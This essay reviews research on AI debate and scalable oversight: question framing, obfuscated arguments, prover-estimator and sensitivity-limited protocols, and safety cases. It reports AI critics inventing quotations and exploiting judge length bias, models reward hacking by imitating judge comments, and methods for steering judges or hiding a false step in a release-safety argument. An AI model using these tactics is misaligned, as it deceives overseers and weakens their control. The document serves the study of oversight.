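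Rewriting can also help people. Ren and colleagues' finished system made users 2.35% less likely to rephrase their searches than the system it replaced. It keeps the original query and ranks videos by their relevance to both versions, which limits the harm a bad rewrite can do. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) finds that language models are good at rewriting people's prompts so that chatbots answer them better, and that the models make plausible assumptions as they rewrite. Each assumption could help the user or change her goal, and she can't tell which unless she sees it.

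A conversation can also change what a person cares about. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) studied people who discussed dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models were instructed to support people's reasoning without making recommendations, but the conversations still temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. In the comparison with deliberative polls, chatbots that weren't instructed to persuade also changed people's opinions.

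### Tests of restating or dividing alone

No published experiment seems to have tested an assistant that only restates or divides a question before a person gives a verdict, though a few come close. In such a test, everyone would see the same evidence, some people would answer the original question and others the assistant's version, and researchers would compare their verdicts.

In the closest test of restating, *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked 1,893 people to recreate a target image by describing it to an image generator, with at least ten attempts each. One group used DALL-E 2, and another used the newer DALL-E 3 and got closer matches. A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their descriptions without their knowledge. The rewriting erased 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2.

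GPT-4 typically added detail or reorganised the description. That might produce a better picture in general, but these users wanted one particular picture. Nobody had lied to them or tried to persuade them, so this is good evidence that restating a request can by itself move the result away from the goal. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because the outcome measured was how closely two images matched, not a judgment. The users also never saw the new wording, whereas an overseer who sees a restated question can reject it.

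*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of dividing a question. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them, and passed those where its confidence was low to people. It then combined the answers into a final one. Participants could see the model's own answers, so the experiment tested the whole procedure, not the division alone. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) has the same limitation, because participants received AI advice as well as a fact-checking task divided into steps.

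Xu and colleagues used this method on 191 questions that the model found difficult, and compared the results with those of people working without help. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required searching. It fell by 41.7 points on a small set of graduate-level science questions.

The method brought no improvement on any of the three sets of questions about deception, in which people read a conversation between a user and an AI assistant and judged whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. GPT-5-mini divided up the subject of the conversation rather than the question about the assistant's behaviour. If the user had asked about gardening, for instance, the subtasks were about gardening advice. A participant could answer all of them correctly without considering whether the assistant was deceiving the user.

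## Whether an opponent cancels the effect of a frame

A rival AI system could have pointed out that questions about gardening don't settle whether an assistant is deceiving its user. But the rival also has to frame the issue, and its frame may offset the first one or add another distortion. Political psychologists studied this problem long before anyone tested debate between AI systems, because voters usually hear more than one side.

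### Competing frames in politics

Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, gave people several problems with equivalence frames, including the disease problem. Some people read a problem in one wording and answered it alone. Others also read the opposite wording before answering. Still others discussed the problem in small groups, whose members had either all read the same wording or read different ones. The usual framing effect appeared among people who answered alone after reading one wording. It shrank sharply, and sometimes vanished, among people who had encountered the opposite wording, either by reading it themselves or through other members of a mixed group.

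Seeing both versions of an equivalence frame lets a reader notice that they describe the same facts. Emphasis frames raise different considerations, so seeing both doesn't expose a mistake. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) asked Americans whether they would let a group with extreme views hold a public rally. Some were reminded of the importance of free speech, some of the risk of violence, and some of both. Either reminder alone moved opinion in its direction. People who heard both were more likely to take the side that matched the values they already held. An experiment on government spending for the poor had a similar result.

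If overseers respond in the same way, a rival would correct the effect of a frame by returning an overseer to her own view of who should carry the burden of proof. This would not work if she had never thought about the burden of proof, because she would have no earlier view to return to.

Competing frames also have to be about equally strong to cancel. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) first asked people to rate how persuasive various frames were, then gave other people different mixtures of strong and weak ones. The issues were limits on urban growth and a rally by an extremist group. Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled. A strong frame prevailed over a weak one, and a frame's strength mattered more than how often people heard it. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition changes the influence of framing but doesn't eliminate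 it.

Suppose half of a large panel would support a release if nobody framed the question, and the effects of frames add up. An assistant's frame raises support by 15 percentage points, to 65%. An equally strong frame from a rival brings support back to 50%, but one that lowers support by only 5 points leaves it at 60%. The panel can't conclude from this that the assistant had the better case, because "strong" in these experiments meant persuasive to the people who rated the frames, and a persuasive frame can rest on a poor argument.

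Chong and Druckman (2010) found in *Dynamic Public Opinion* that opposing messages neutralised one another when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it. A rival that responds a week after the assistant's briefing could therefore have too little influence if the overseer read the briefing carefully, and too much if the overseer did not.

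### Rhetorical techniques in AI debates

In AI debate, each side usually gets the same number of turns, but one may argue in a way that exploits the judge's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), using 68 debates about four detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each described the scene, argued its case and gave a rebuttal.

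In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used one of four techniques: anchoring the judge on information from earlier in the debate, committing logical fallacies, using professional-sounding jargon, or arguing at greater length. The other four debates used none of these. The side with the right answer used the technique in half of the 64 debates and the side with the wrong answer used it in the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of the technique from any advantage of being right.

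Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for choosing correctly. On average, people chose a side about 17 percentage points more often when it used a technique than when its opponent did. Half of that difference, 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), is the average shift towards the side using the technique. Estimates of this shift for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

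The result may overstate what such techniques usually achieve. Liu and colleagues showed every manipulated debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the side with the technique and none moved away. They rewrote the debates that failed. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so people who preferred them may have responded to that reason as well as to the length.

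The researchers made each manipulated debate by rewriting only the speeches of the side that used the technique. They kept the other side's speeches unchanged from the plain debate, so the opponent never had a chance to point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. The experiment therefore shows that the presence of an opponent doesn't neutralise these techniques, but it didn't test what happens when the opponent attacks them.

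Weak evidence suggests that such an attack might work. The 88 people who correctly identified which side was using a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But people were asked about bias only after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

The experiment also tested rhetoric only within a fixed agenda. Both debaters answered the same question about the same two suspects and used the same evidence. Neither could propose a third suspect or argue that the judge should ask a different question.

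### Debate compared with a single adviser

An opponent can still be useful if a judge would do worse after hearing only one side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared hearing one side with hearing both, using pairs of statements about science and technology. One pair was about whether the United States had restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or had only funded research and then given up. People chose a statement, read or took part in an exchange with Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

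| | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant. People in consultancy changed their minds more often, but about as many moved away from the truth as towards it. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger rise than in debate.

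This is good evidence that debate corrected mistakes, but weaker evidence that it beats consultancy. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, which left it more room to improve, and the nine-point gap between the groups' final scores could have arisen by chance in samples of this size. The consultant also argued for the wrong statement half the time, so someone who always agreed with the consultant would have been right in 50% of cases, close to what people achieved.

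Carro and colleagues also asked people beforehand about each general topic, such as whether anyone had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. After the debate, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44% among people with the wrong general belief, and from 62% to 70% among people with the right one. The groups were too small for either change to be statistically significant, but the results suggest that an opponent can weaken the influence of a mistaken starting belief without removing it.

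The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a change that was not quite significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Models that already know most of the answers have little to gain from a debate, but that doesn't explain why some did worse.

This may be partly because a judge can use a debate to defend what it already believes. The researchers instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the right general belief and others to hold the wrong one. After a debate, they asked about a different question within the same topic. The copies with the right belief scored 96%, up from 89% before, and those with the wrong belief scored 6%, down from 15%. Consultancy, in which the judge hears only one adviser, brought the two groups closer together. The judge often deferred to a single adviser, whereas a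 debate always supplied an argument for the side it already favoured. Similarly, people in the rally survey who heard both frames relied on their own values.

### Speaking first and speaking last

Two opposing arguments may have unequal effects because of their order. In the detective debates, people chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. They also chose the side with the rhetorical technique more often when that side spoke first.

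The gap is large, but differences between the stories may explain some or all of it. The side with the right answer always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two. If the stories where it spoke first were easier, people would have done better on them in any order. The two accuracy figures average about 52%, barely better than choosing a suspect at random, so differences between the stories could matter a great deal.

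An earlier experiment found the opposite, an advantage in speaking second. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four language models debate 145 moral and other contentious questions before an AI judge. When the debaters took turns, the second one won significantly more than half the debates in every pairing of models but one. It could read its opponent's argument before replying, and its opponent could not answer its last speech.

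The first speaker had the advantage when the debaters decided the result. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped one strong model with two copies of a weaker one. The three spoke in turn for four rounds and then voted. In cases where the strong model and the weaker ones initially disagreed and the group ended with one of their answers, the group chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The group's overall accuracy was 68.8% when the strong model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. Only the first speaker answers before hearing anyone else, and the others may then adopt its answer. Instructing the strong model to be less agreeable when it spoke last restored almost half of its lost influence and most of the lost accuracy.

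These findings are compatible because the speaking order gave the debaters different advantages. An early speaker can influence the other participants, while a late speaker can leave an onlooker with an unanswered argument. Neither advantage exists if both sides write each round at the same time. *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used such a system to decide whether passages of text were relevant to search queries. Two copies of a model started with opposite positions, and in each round both responded to the previous round's arguments. Swapping their starting positions made no difference.

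Simultaneous speeches also let a developer show a judge the same debate twice, with the sides' positions on the page swapped, and discard verdicts that change. This doesn't work when debaters take turns, because each reply depends on the speech before it.

### When the overseer has already heard an answer

An assistant that has restated a question and recommended an answer has in effect spoken first, even if the debate that follows is simultaneous. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an answer they have already seen. They gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct. They then saw which answer a 2023 version of GPT-4 had chosen and its reasoning, knowing that the model was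 right most of the time. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

Their confidence in the model's answer rose when they saw it and again after the research, even when the answer was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding no contradiction is evidence for an answer if the search would probably have uncovered one. Confidence rose less when the model was wrong, so the research had some value. But nonexperts in surgery or Lojban often couldn't have recognised a contradiction, and in those cases finding none should have barely changed their confidence.

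Half of the participants also received six questions from the same model, meant to help them check its answer. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. The model was right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done slightly better by accepting all its answers. The questions reduced people's trust in the model when it was right, but not when it was wrong. Experts thought that only 39% of the questions about wrong answers would steer a nonexpert towards the truth. An overseer who lets an assistant choose how she checks its work may therefore spend her time on questions that can't expose its errors.

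An opponent might choose better questions, but the main experiment did not include one. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each with help from an older model. Those who could only chat with it were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also read one short argument for each answer and 75% for the model alone. Recchia and colleagues did not test a debate with several rounds.

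They also point out that experiments with human judges have compared debate with an easily beaten alternative, a consultant that has to defend an assigned answer. A real assistant usually recommends the answer it considers right. They knew of no published test with human judges in which any oversight method did better than a leading model that chose its own answer.

### Critics as judges' assistants

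In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used this harder comparison, though with AI judges. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem and defended its answer to a weaker judge. In debate, a critic also examined the answer and chose whether to agree with it. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five combinations of models. In those three, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

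The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the two combinations that showed no improvement, the judges checked less once a critic had spoken and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic. A single critique brought nearly all of the benefit, so long exchanges may be unnecessary when a judge can check an answer directly.

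Rewarding a critic for winning could make it more useful or more misleading. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind that trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with rewards based on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that imitated the judge's own. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

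The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge's ability to recognise correct answers stayed about the same through most of the training. Accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. With the critic, the peak was only about two points higher, but accuracy also stayed near it. That matters for tasks where nobody knows the right answers, because a developer then can't tell when to stop training.

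In early trials, the critic exploited the judge's bias towards length by writing longer and longer critiques, and soon won on almost every problem. The researchers stopped this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think that training with debate will produce critics that exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Critics were still dishonest under the limit. When the judge could give only very short answers and couldn't reason privately, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the problem. Letting the first debater reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, although that debater also started using capital letters and making accusations. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because its reward depended on the judge rejecting them.

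Kenton and colleagues describe two other experiments from 2026. In one, by Wells and others, training made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In the other, by Gould and others, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic against its opponent added little. A critic can therefore improve the answers a system learns to give even if its arguments would mislead an overseer who read them.

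### Rivals who accept the question

All these AI debates were about answers to a fixed question. The results support using a rival to find errors in those answers, especially when the rival knows more than the judge and the judge can check its claims. They don't show that a rival would correct the question itself, for example when its wording has shifted the burden of proof.

The political experiments more closely resemble a dispute over the question, because their opposing frames raised different considerations about the same decision. A comparable opponent would respond to "Is there evidence that the system is dangerous?" by asking "Is there evidence that it is safe?" An overseer who saw both questions would have a good chance of noticing that they place the burden of proof differently, and would then have to decide where it belongs. If she had no view of her own, she might go with the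 more persuasive wording. Two opposing frames can also leave out the same thing. For example, one side might stress the benefits of releasing the system now and the other the case for cancelling it, while neither mentions a limited trial.

A rival also needs a reason to object to the question. In the mathematics experiment, the critic sometimes complained that a problem's wording was ambiguous, for example about whether its numbers had to be real. The judge seldom accepted these complaints and was usually right, because they were quibbles. But a judge that learns to dismiss such complaints may also dismiss a sound one. Similarly, the word limit keeps a critic from winning by length, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. In the 2019 physics debates, the honest side had particular trouble explaining why a set of true claims didn't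 settle the puzzle, and 150 words may be too few to explain this when a question has been divided into many parts.

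## Whether a misleading breakdown can be detected

Even with enough words to explain an error, a critic must first find it. In the ice cube puzzle, the dishonest debater's claims were all true, and the honest debater knew what they left out. But a dishonest debater can also divide a question into claims that would together settle it if true, when one of them is false and neither debater can tell which. AI safety researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

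### Knowing that an argument is wrong but not where

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A security company published it as a challenge to find them. Suppose two debaters who can't find them argue about whether the number is prime. Both know it isn't, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The honest debater presents the result of a test and a proof that the test works.

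The dishonest debater argues that the number is prime. A number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so he only has to rule out factors up to that point. He picks a number X in that range and claims that the number has no prime factor in the range below X and none above it. If both claims were true, the number would be prime.

The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false, but not which. If she could always tell, she could keep narrowing the range until she found the factor. Her opponent chooses X so that, as far as anyone knows, the factor is equally likely to be on either side, and she has to guess. He then does the same with the range she attacks, and she has to guess again. After ten rounds, the chance that she is still attacking a false claim is 1 in 1,024. Cross-examination doesn't help, because he isn't changing the meaning of his claims.

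He can also make the same complaint about her proof, saying that one of its steps must be wrong but he doesn't know which. Suppose each argument has 1,000 steps, with one false step in his and none in hers. A judge who checks one of his steps at random will find it correct 99.9% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 900 of his steps.

In this example, the judge might still be able to tell the arguments apart. The honest debater can explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than finding a factor of an enormous number. Her opponent's failure to find a mistake is therefore evidence for her proof, while her failure to find the factor is hardly evidence for his argument.

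### Obfuscation in ordinary language

The team that ran the physics debates found arguments that were harder to tell apart. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. They also described a general method that would also work for a release decision.

Suppose both debaters know that a system is unsafe on long unsupervised tasks, and one of them has to argue that it is safe. He picks a statement that seems about as likely to be true as false, such as "the system plans long tasks the same way as short ones". He then makes two claims, that the statement is true and that if it is true, the system is safe. Since the system is unsafe, the second claim is false if the statement is true, and the first is false if it isn't. An opponent who knows no more than he does about how the system plans can't tell which claim is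 false. The debater arguing for safety can defend each claim by splitting it in two the same way, so after ten rounds he has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. An experienced physicist may trust an answer because she has solved many similar problems and knows which approaches tend to work. She can't pass that experience on to a layperson in a debate, so she has to build a long argument out of simple steps. That argument differs from her real reasons, and as with an obfuscated argument, one bad step could ruin it.

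The evidence for this comes from arguments the team built about a few puzzles, including the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The team didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. The examples show that obfuscation is possible outside cryptography, but not how often AI debaters would use it or how often a strong opponent would fail to answer it.

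Amplification has the same weakness, even without a dishonest debater. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a division that includes questions the model can't answer. Suppose someone tests whether RSA-2048 is prime by dividing the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and asking a model whether each one contains a factor. The model can't find the factor, but "no" is the right answer for 999 of the ranges, so it answers "no" every time. Together, the answers wrongly imply that the number is prime. The overseer can't always tell such a tree of questions from a good one without working through all of it.

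Models seem able to divide some questions well when nobody is trying to mislead. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a method in which a model searching for an answer divides the question into requirements and checks candidate answers against them. Human reviewers found all 30 sampled divisions from GPT-5-mini faithful to the original question, and 29 of 30 from Gemini 3 Flash. With samples this small, the true error rate could still be 10% or more. These questions also listed their own requirements, unlike the release question.

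### Prover-estimator debate

Under the older rules of debate, an opponent who can't find the flaw in an argument loses. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, reverse this. Alice, the prover, has to show where her opponent is wrong. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each of her claims is. In outline, the debate goes as follows:

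1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A computer picks one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out which answer it implies. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
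5. Alice picks one of the subclaims, and they repeat the process from step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and that verdict replaces the random pick.

For example, suppose Bob says a system has a 60% chance of being safe, and Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.2 on average if his probabilities for her subclaims then imply an 80% chance, and loses 0.1 if they imply 50%. She also gets a small initial reward that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

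These rules remove the incentive to obfuscate. Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that each is empty. Bob doesn't know where the factor is, so he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a range, says that 90% is too low, and a human somehow determines whether the range is empty. Nine times out of ten it is, and she gains 0.1. One time out of ten it contains the factor, and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing unless she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

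### Why the argument has to be stable

The new rules make things harder for an honest prover. Suppose Alice correctly claims that a system is safe because 20 subclaims are all true. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is then certain her conclusion is wrong, although he gives each subclaim a 95% chance of being true. Alice knows he is badly wrong about the conclusion, but whichever subclaim she picks, he is wrong by only five percentage points.

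Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the division to be stable. This means that if each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's probability of being wrong must be at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. In Alice's argument, a 5% doubt about each subclaim can overturn the conclusion completely, so ρ is 20.

A majority of many studies is much more stable. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support a drug, and that the drug works if at least 50 do. Her conclusion is wrong only if at least 17 of the 66 don't really support it. If Bob is certain that she is wrong, his doubts about the 66 studies must average at least 17/66, or about 26%, so ρ is slightly less than 4. Alice can then pick a study about which he is wrong by at least that much. The original version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three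 of its authors found the error and corrected it in a version that appeared in July 2026.

The theorem guarantees that an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and whose division is stable can secure a certain reward, whatever Bob does. If Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to what her correct answers earn, even if her arguments are obfuscated or unstable. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the bound on how much more includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each division. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so the theorem is useful only when each division has just a few subclaims.

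The protection against dishonesty holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still win with a wrong answer to a particular one. Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, and the paper recommends that developers train Bob several times for each time they train Alice. These results are mathematical, and the paper leaves experiments with language models to later work. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide questions.

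Alice chooses both the division and the subclaim to examine next. This seems to give her more control over the agenda than the older rules did, but she has to use it to expose Bob's mistakes. If neither debater can find a flaw, Bob wins. In a debate about releasing a system, this rule puts the burden of proof on whoever argues that the system is safe.

### A protocol that rejects sensitive arguments

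A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), gives a guarantee for each individual question. It starts with a one-step check that everyone accepts before the debate. The check includes a rule for combining the answers to subquestions, such as "go with the majority". A debater who proposes a division that the check rejects loses at once.

If the check accepts Alice's division, she says which subclaims are true and which are false, and her answers must imply the conclusion she is defending. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in those answers, using fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random and is more likely to pick one that matters more to the conclusion. They divide that subclaim in the same way, and repeat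 the process until they reach one that a human can judge.

In the example of the 99 studies, Bob would pick one of the 66 that Alice says support the drug. If her conclusion is wrong, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so he has at least a 26% chance of picking one of the 17, even without knowing which they are. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support the drug, a single mistake could overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. Alice then loses if the limit is 4, even if she is right.

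With a limit of ρ and *d* levels of division, a wrong answer has at least a 1 in ρ^*d* chance of losing, whatever Alice does. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates are enough to catch a wrong answer with 95% probability. If every division had 99 parts, checking the whole three-level tree would mean judging 970,299 claims. An honest Alice always wins if she can find divisions within the limit and answer their subclaims.

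Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same tree if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Any reliable protocol needs a number of questions proportional to ρ^*d*. A better protocol therefore can't avoid this requirement for long arguments in which every step is essential, unless it uses some other information about how people judge.

This is a problem for many safety arguments. A system is safe only if none of its risks is unacceptable, so a case that covers 20 separate risks has a ρ of 20. If the limit is 4, Alice will lose even if the system is safe. An overseer could raise the limit to 20, but with two levels, a false answer might then have only a 1 in 400 chance of losing each debate. An overseer who keeps the low limit shouldn't treat Alice's defeat as evidence of danger, since she may have lost only because the argument was too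 sensitive to check without much effort.

The overseer may not need an opposing debater if the conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction of the human answers. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes ways to check a single AI system's work in such cases. If the fraction is 5%, the overseer has to check roughly a fixed multiple of 20 answers, however many the full computation uses. No such method works for every computation, because some conclusions depend on every answer.

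| Protocol | Who divides the question | Who picks the part to examine | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older recursive debate | The debater defending an answer | The opponent | The honest side wins if it can find the flaw |
| Prover-estimator debate | The prover | The prover | Honesty pays on average |
| Li and colleagues | Alice | Bob, at random | Every wrong answer risks defeat |
| Chen and colleagues | Whoever specifies the computation in advance | The verifier | Spot checks expose a wrong answer with high probability |

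### The check that has to recognise a bad division

Li and colleagues' theorem assumes that the one-step check accepts a division only if the right answers to the parts give the right answer to the whole. The check can still reject a sound division that is too hard to verify.

To catch the misleading breakdown of the ice cube puzzle, the check would have to detect that two questions about the air bubble leave out the ice above the waterline. In the release example, it would have to reject the rule "release the system if it passes these three kinds of test" because nobody has tested long unsupervised tasks. If it accepts the rule, Alice can answer all three questions truthfully and win. Bob can calculate how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the listed answers, but the calculation doesn't account for questions missing from the list.

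Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify whether a division is valid. The physics debates and the fault-tree experiments give some reason to doubt this. In the debates, true claims within a wrong breakdown misled the judges, and in the experiments, people failed to notice large missing branches. The newer protocols therefore deal well with false subclaims that nobody can locate, but they rely on the one-step check to catch true subclaims that don't settle the question.

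### When the judge is wrong in a predictable way

Both protocols also rely on human judgement at the end. In 2025, UK AISI described how this could fail. It modelled the human judge as an oracle that the rest of the procedure can query but not inspect. These queries happen at the leaves of the tree, where the questions are small enough for a person to answer.

An overseer can manage random mistakes in the answers to the smallest subquestions by asking several times or asking several people. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or taking a majority vote to make a conclusion more robust. But this doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake. A procedure can avoid such systematic errors only by asking different questions.

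Suppose there are 10,000 possible leaf questions about a release, and the judge gives the wrong answer to 100 of them (1%), perhaps because they use a technical term that she misunderstands. If she decides by the majority of her answers to 21 questions chosen at random, the chance that her verdict is wrong is less than one in a trillion. But if the assistant chooses the questions, it can take all 21 from the 100 she gets wrong, and her verdict will be wrong every time.

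An assistant can exploit a judge's misunderstanding without knowing about it. If developers reward debaters for winning, training will favour arguments that end in questions the judge gets wrong in the debater's favour. Bob's random choice in Li and colleagues' protocol doesn't prevent this, because Alice writes the subclaims he chooses from.

UK AISI suggests letting Bob replace some of the judge's answers, up to 1% of them if people are wrong about at most 1% of questions. In the example, he could replace the answers to the 100 bad questions, and Alice would need an argument that didn't depend on them. To stop Bob from choosing answers to suit his case as the debate goes on, a copy of him from the start of the debate decides which ones to replace, and the overseer tests the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't replace too many. If both debaters have unlimited computing power,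 Alice can win only with an argument that holds even if 1% of the answers are wrong.

It is hard to decide what the 1% is a percentage of. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could lead them to very different ones. If the overseer counts only the questions that debates reach, and these all come from the 100 bad ones, the judge's error rate is 100%. The assumption behind the rule is then false, and letting Bob overrule 1% of her answers won't help. Developers can observe which questions debates reach, but they may not know the normal mix of questions.

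Even with the right mix, the rule may give Bob too much power. A commenter on the proposal objected that the answers relevant to one question might be a tiny fraction of all answers, so Bob could overrule all of them and Alice would lose even when she was right. The commenter also asked how to measure the error rate on questions whose answers nobody knows. One reply was that developers could raise the allowance until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. The allowance would then depend on how much the system can tolerate while still making progress, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

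In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list "biased and context-sensitive judgement" among five bottlenecks in human supervision. The effects of wording and grouping on people's judgements are examples of this, so an assistant that writes the leaf questions may influence how often the judge is wrong as well as which of her existing mistakes matter.

### Sound evidence that adds up wrongly

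An overseer can also reach the wrong conclusion when every piece of evidence is sound and she knows what each one shows. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI agents write ten research papers, each giving some evidence that a new model isn't scheming, that is, isn't pursuing a hidden objective. Together the papers look convincing, but if they all depend on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory could undermine all of them.

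Suppose the overseer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the new model is scheming, and each paper doubles the odds against scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming after ten papers are 1,024 to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose that, after reading the papers, she still thinks there is a 10% chance that their shared theory is wrong, in which case they provide no evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher.

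A debate about each paper might not reveal this, because every paper could be correct given its assumptions and the mistake is in how the overseer combines them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods don't handle this well. Debate usually breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whose parts are simple to combine. In a safety assessment, each part gives a probability, and the overseer needs to know how the parts depend on one another. Prover-estimator debate can represent this dependence because Bob gives a probability for every combination of subclaims, but that takes too much work for more than a few subclaims at a time.

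Papers by AI agents may have more in common than papers by different people, because the agents can share training data and even weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. This dependence can also be hard to find, since a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are. An overseer could ask an agent to select a few key papers so that she has less to combine, but she would then have to trust the selection, which gives the agent another form of agenda control.

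Dividing an assessment can also produce questions that are hard to judge. For example, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model reveals about a different model. Bowkis and colleagues think the division is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say nobody knows how often this is true in AI alignment research.

### What a safety case has to assume

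*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it this way while it works.

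Buhl and colleagues, who wrote with prover-estimator debate in mind, have to assume that the debate rules prevent obfuscated arguments from winning and that small errors in the subclaims don't change the conclusion. They also have to assume that the agent doesn't hold back in training by avoiding strategies that would earn high rewards. They note that without cross-examination, judges who see only the lowest-level subclaims might not notice a term whose meaning shifts from one subclaim to another.

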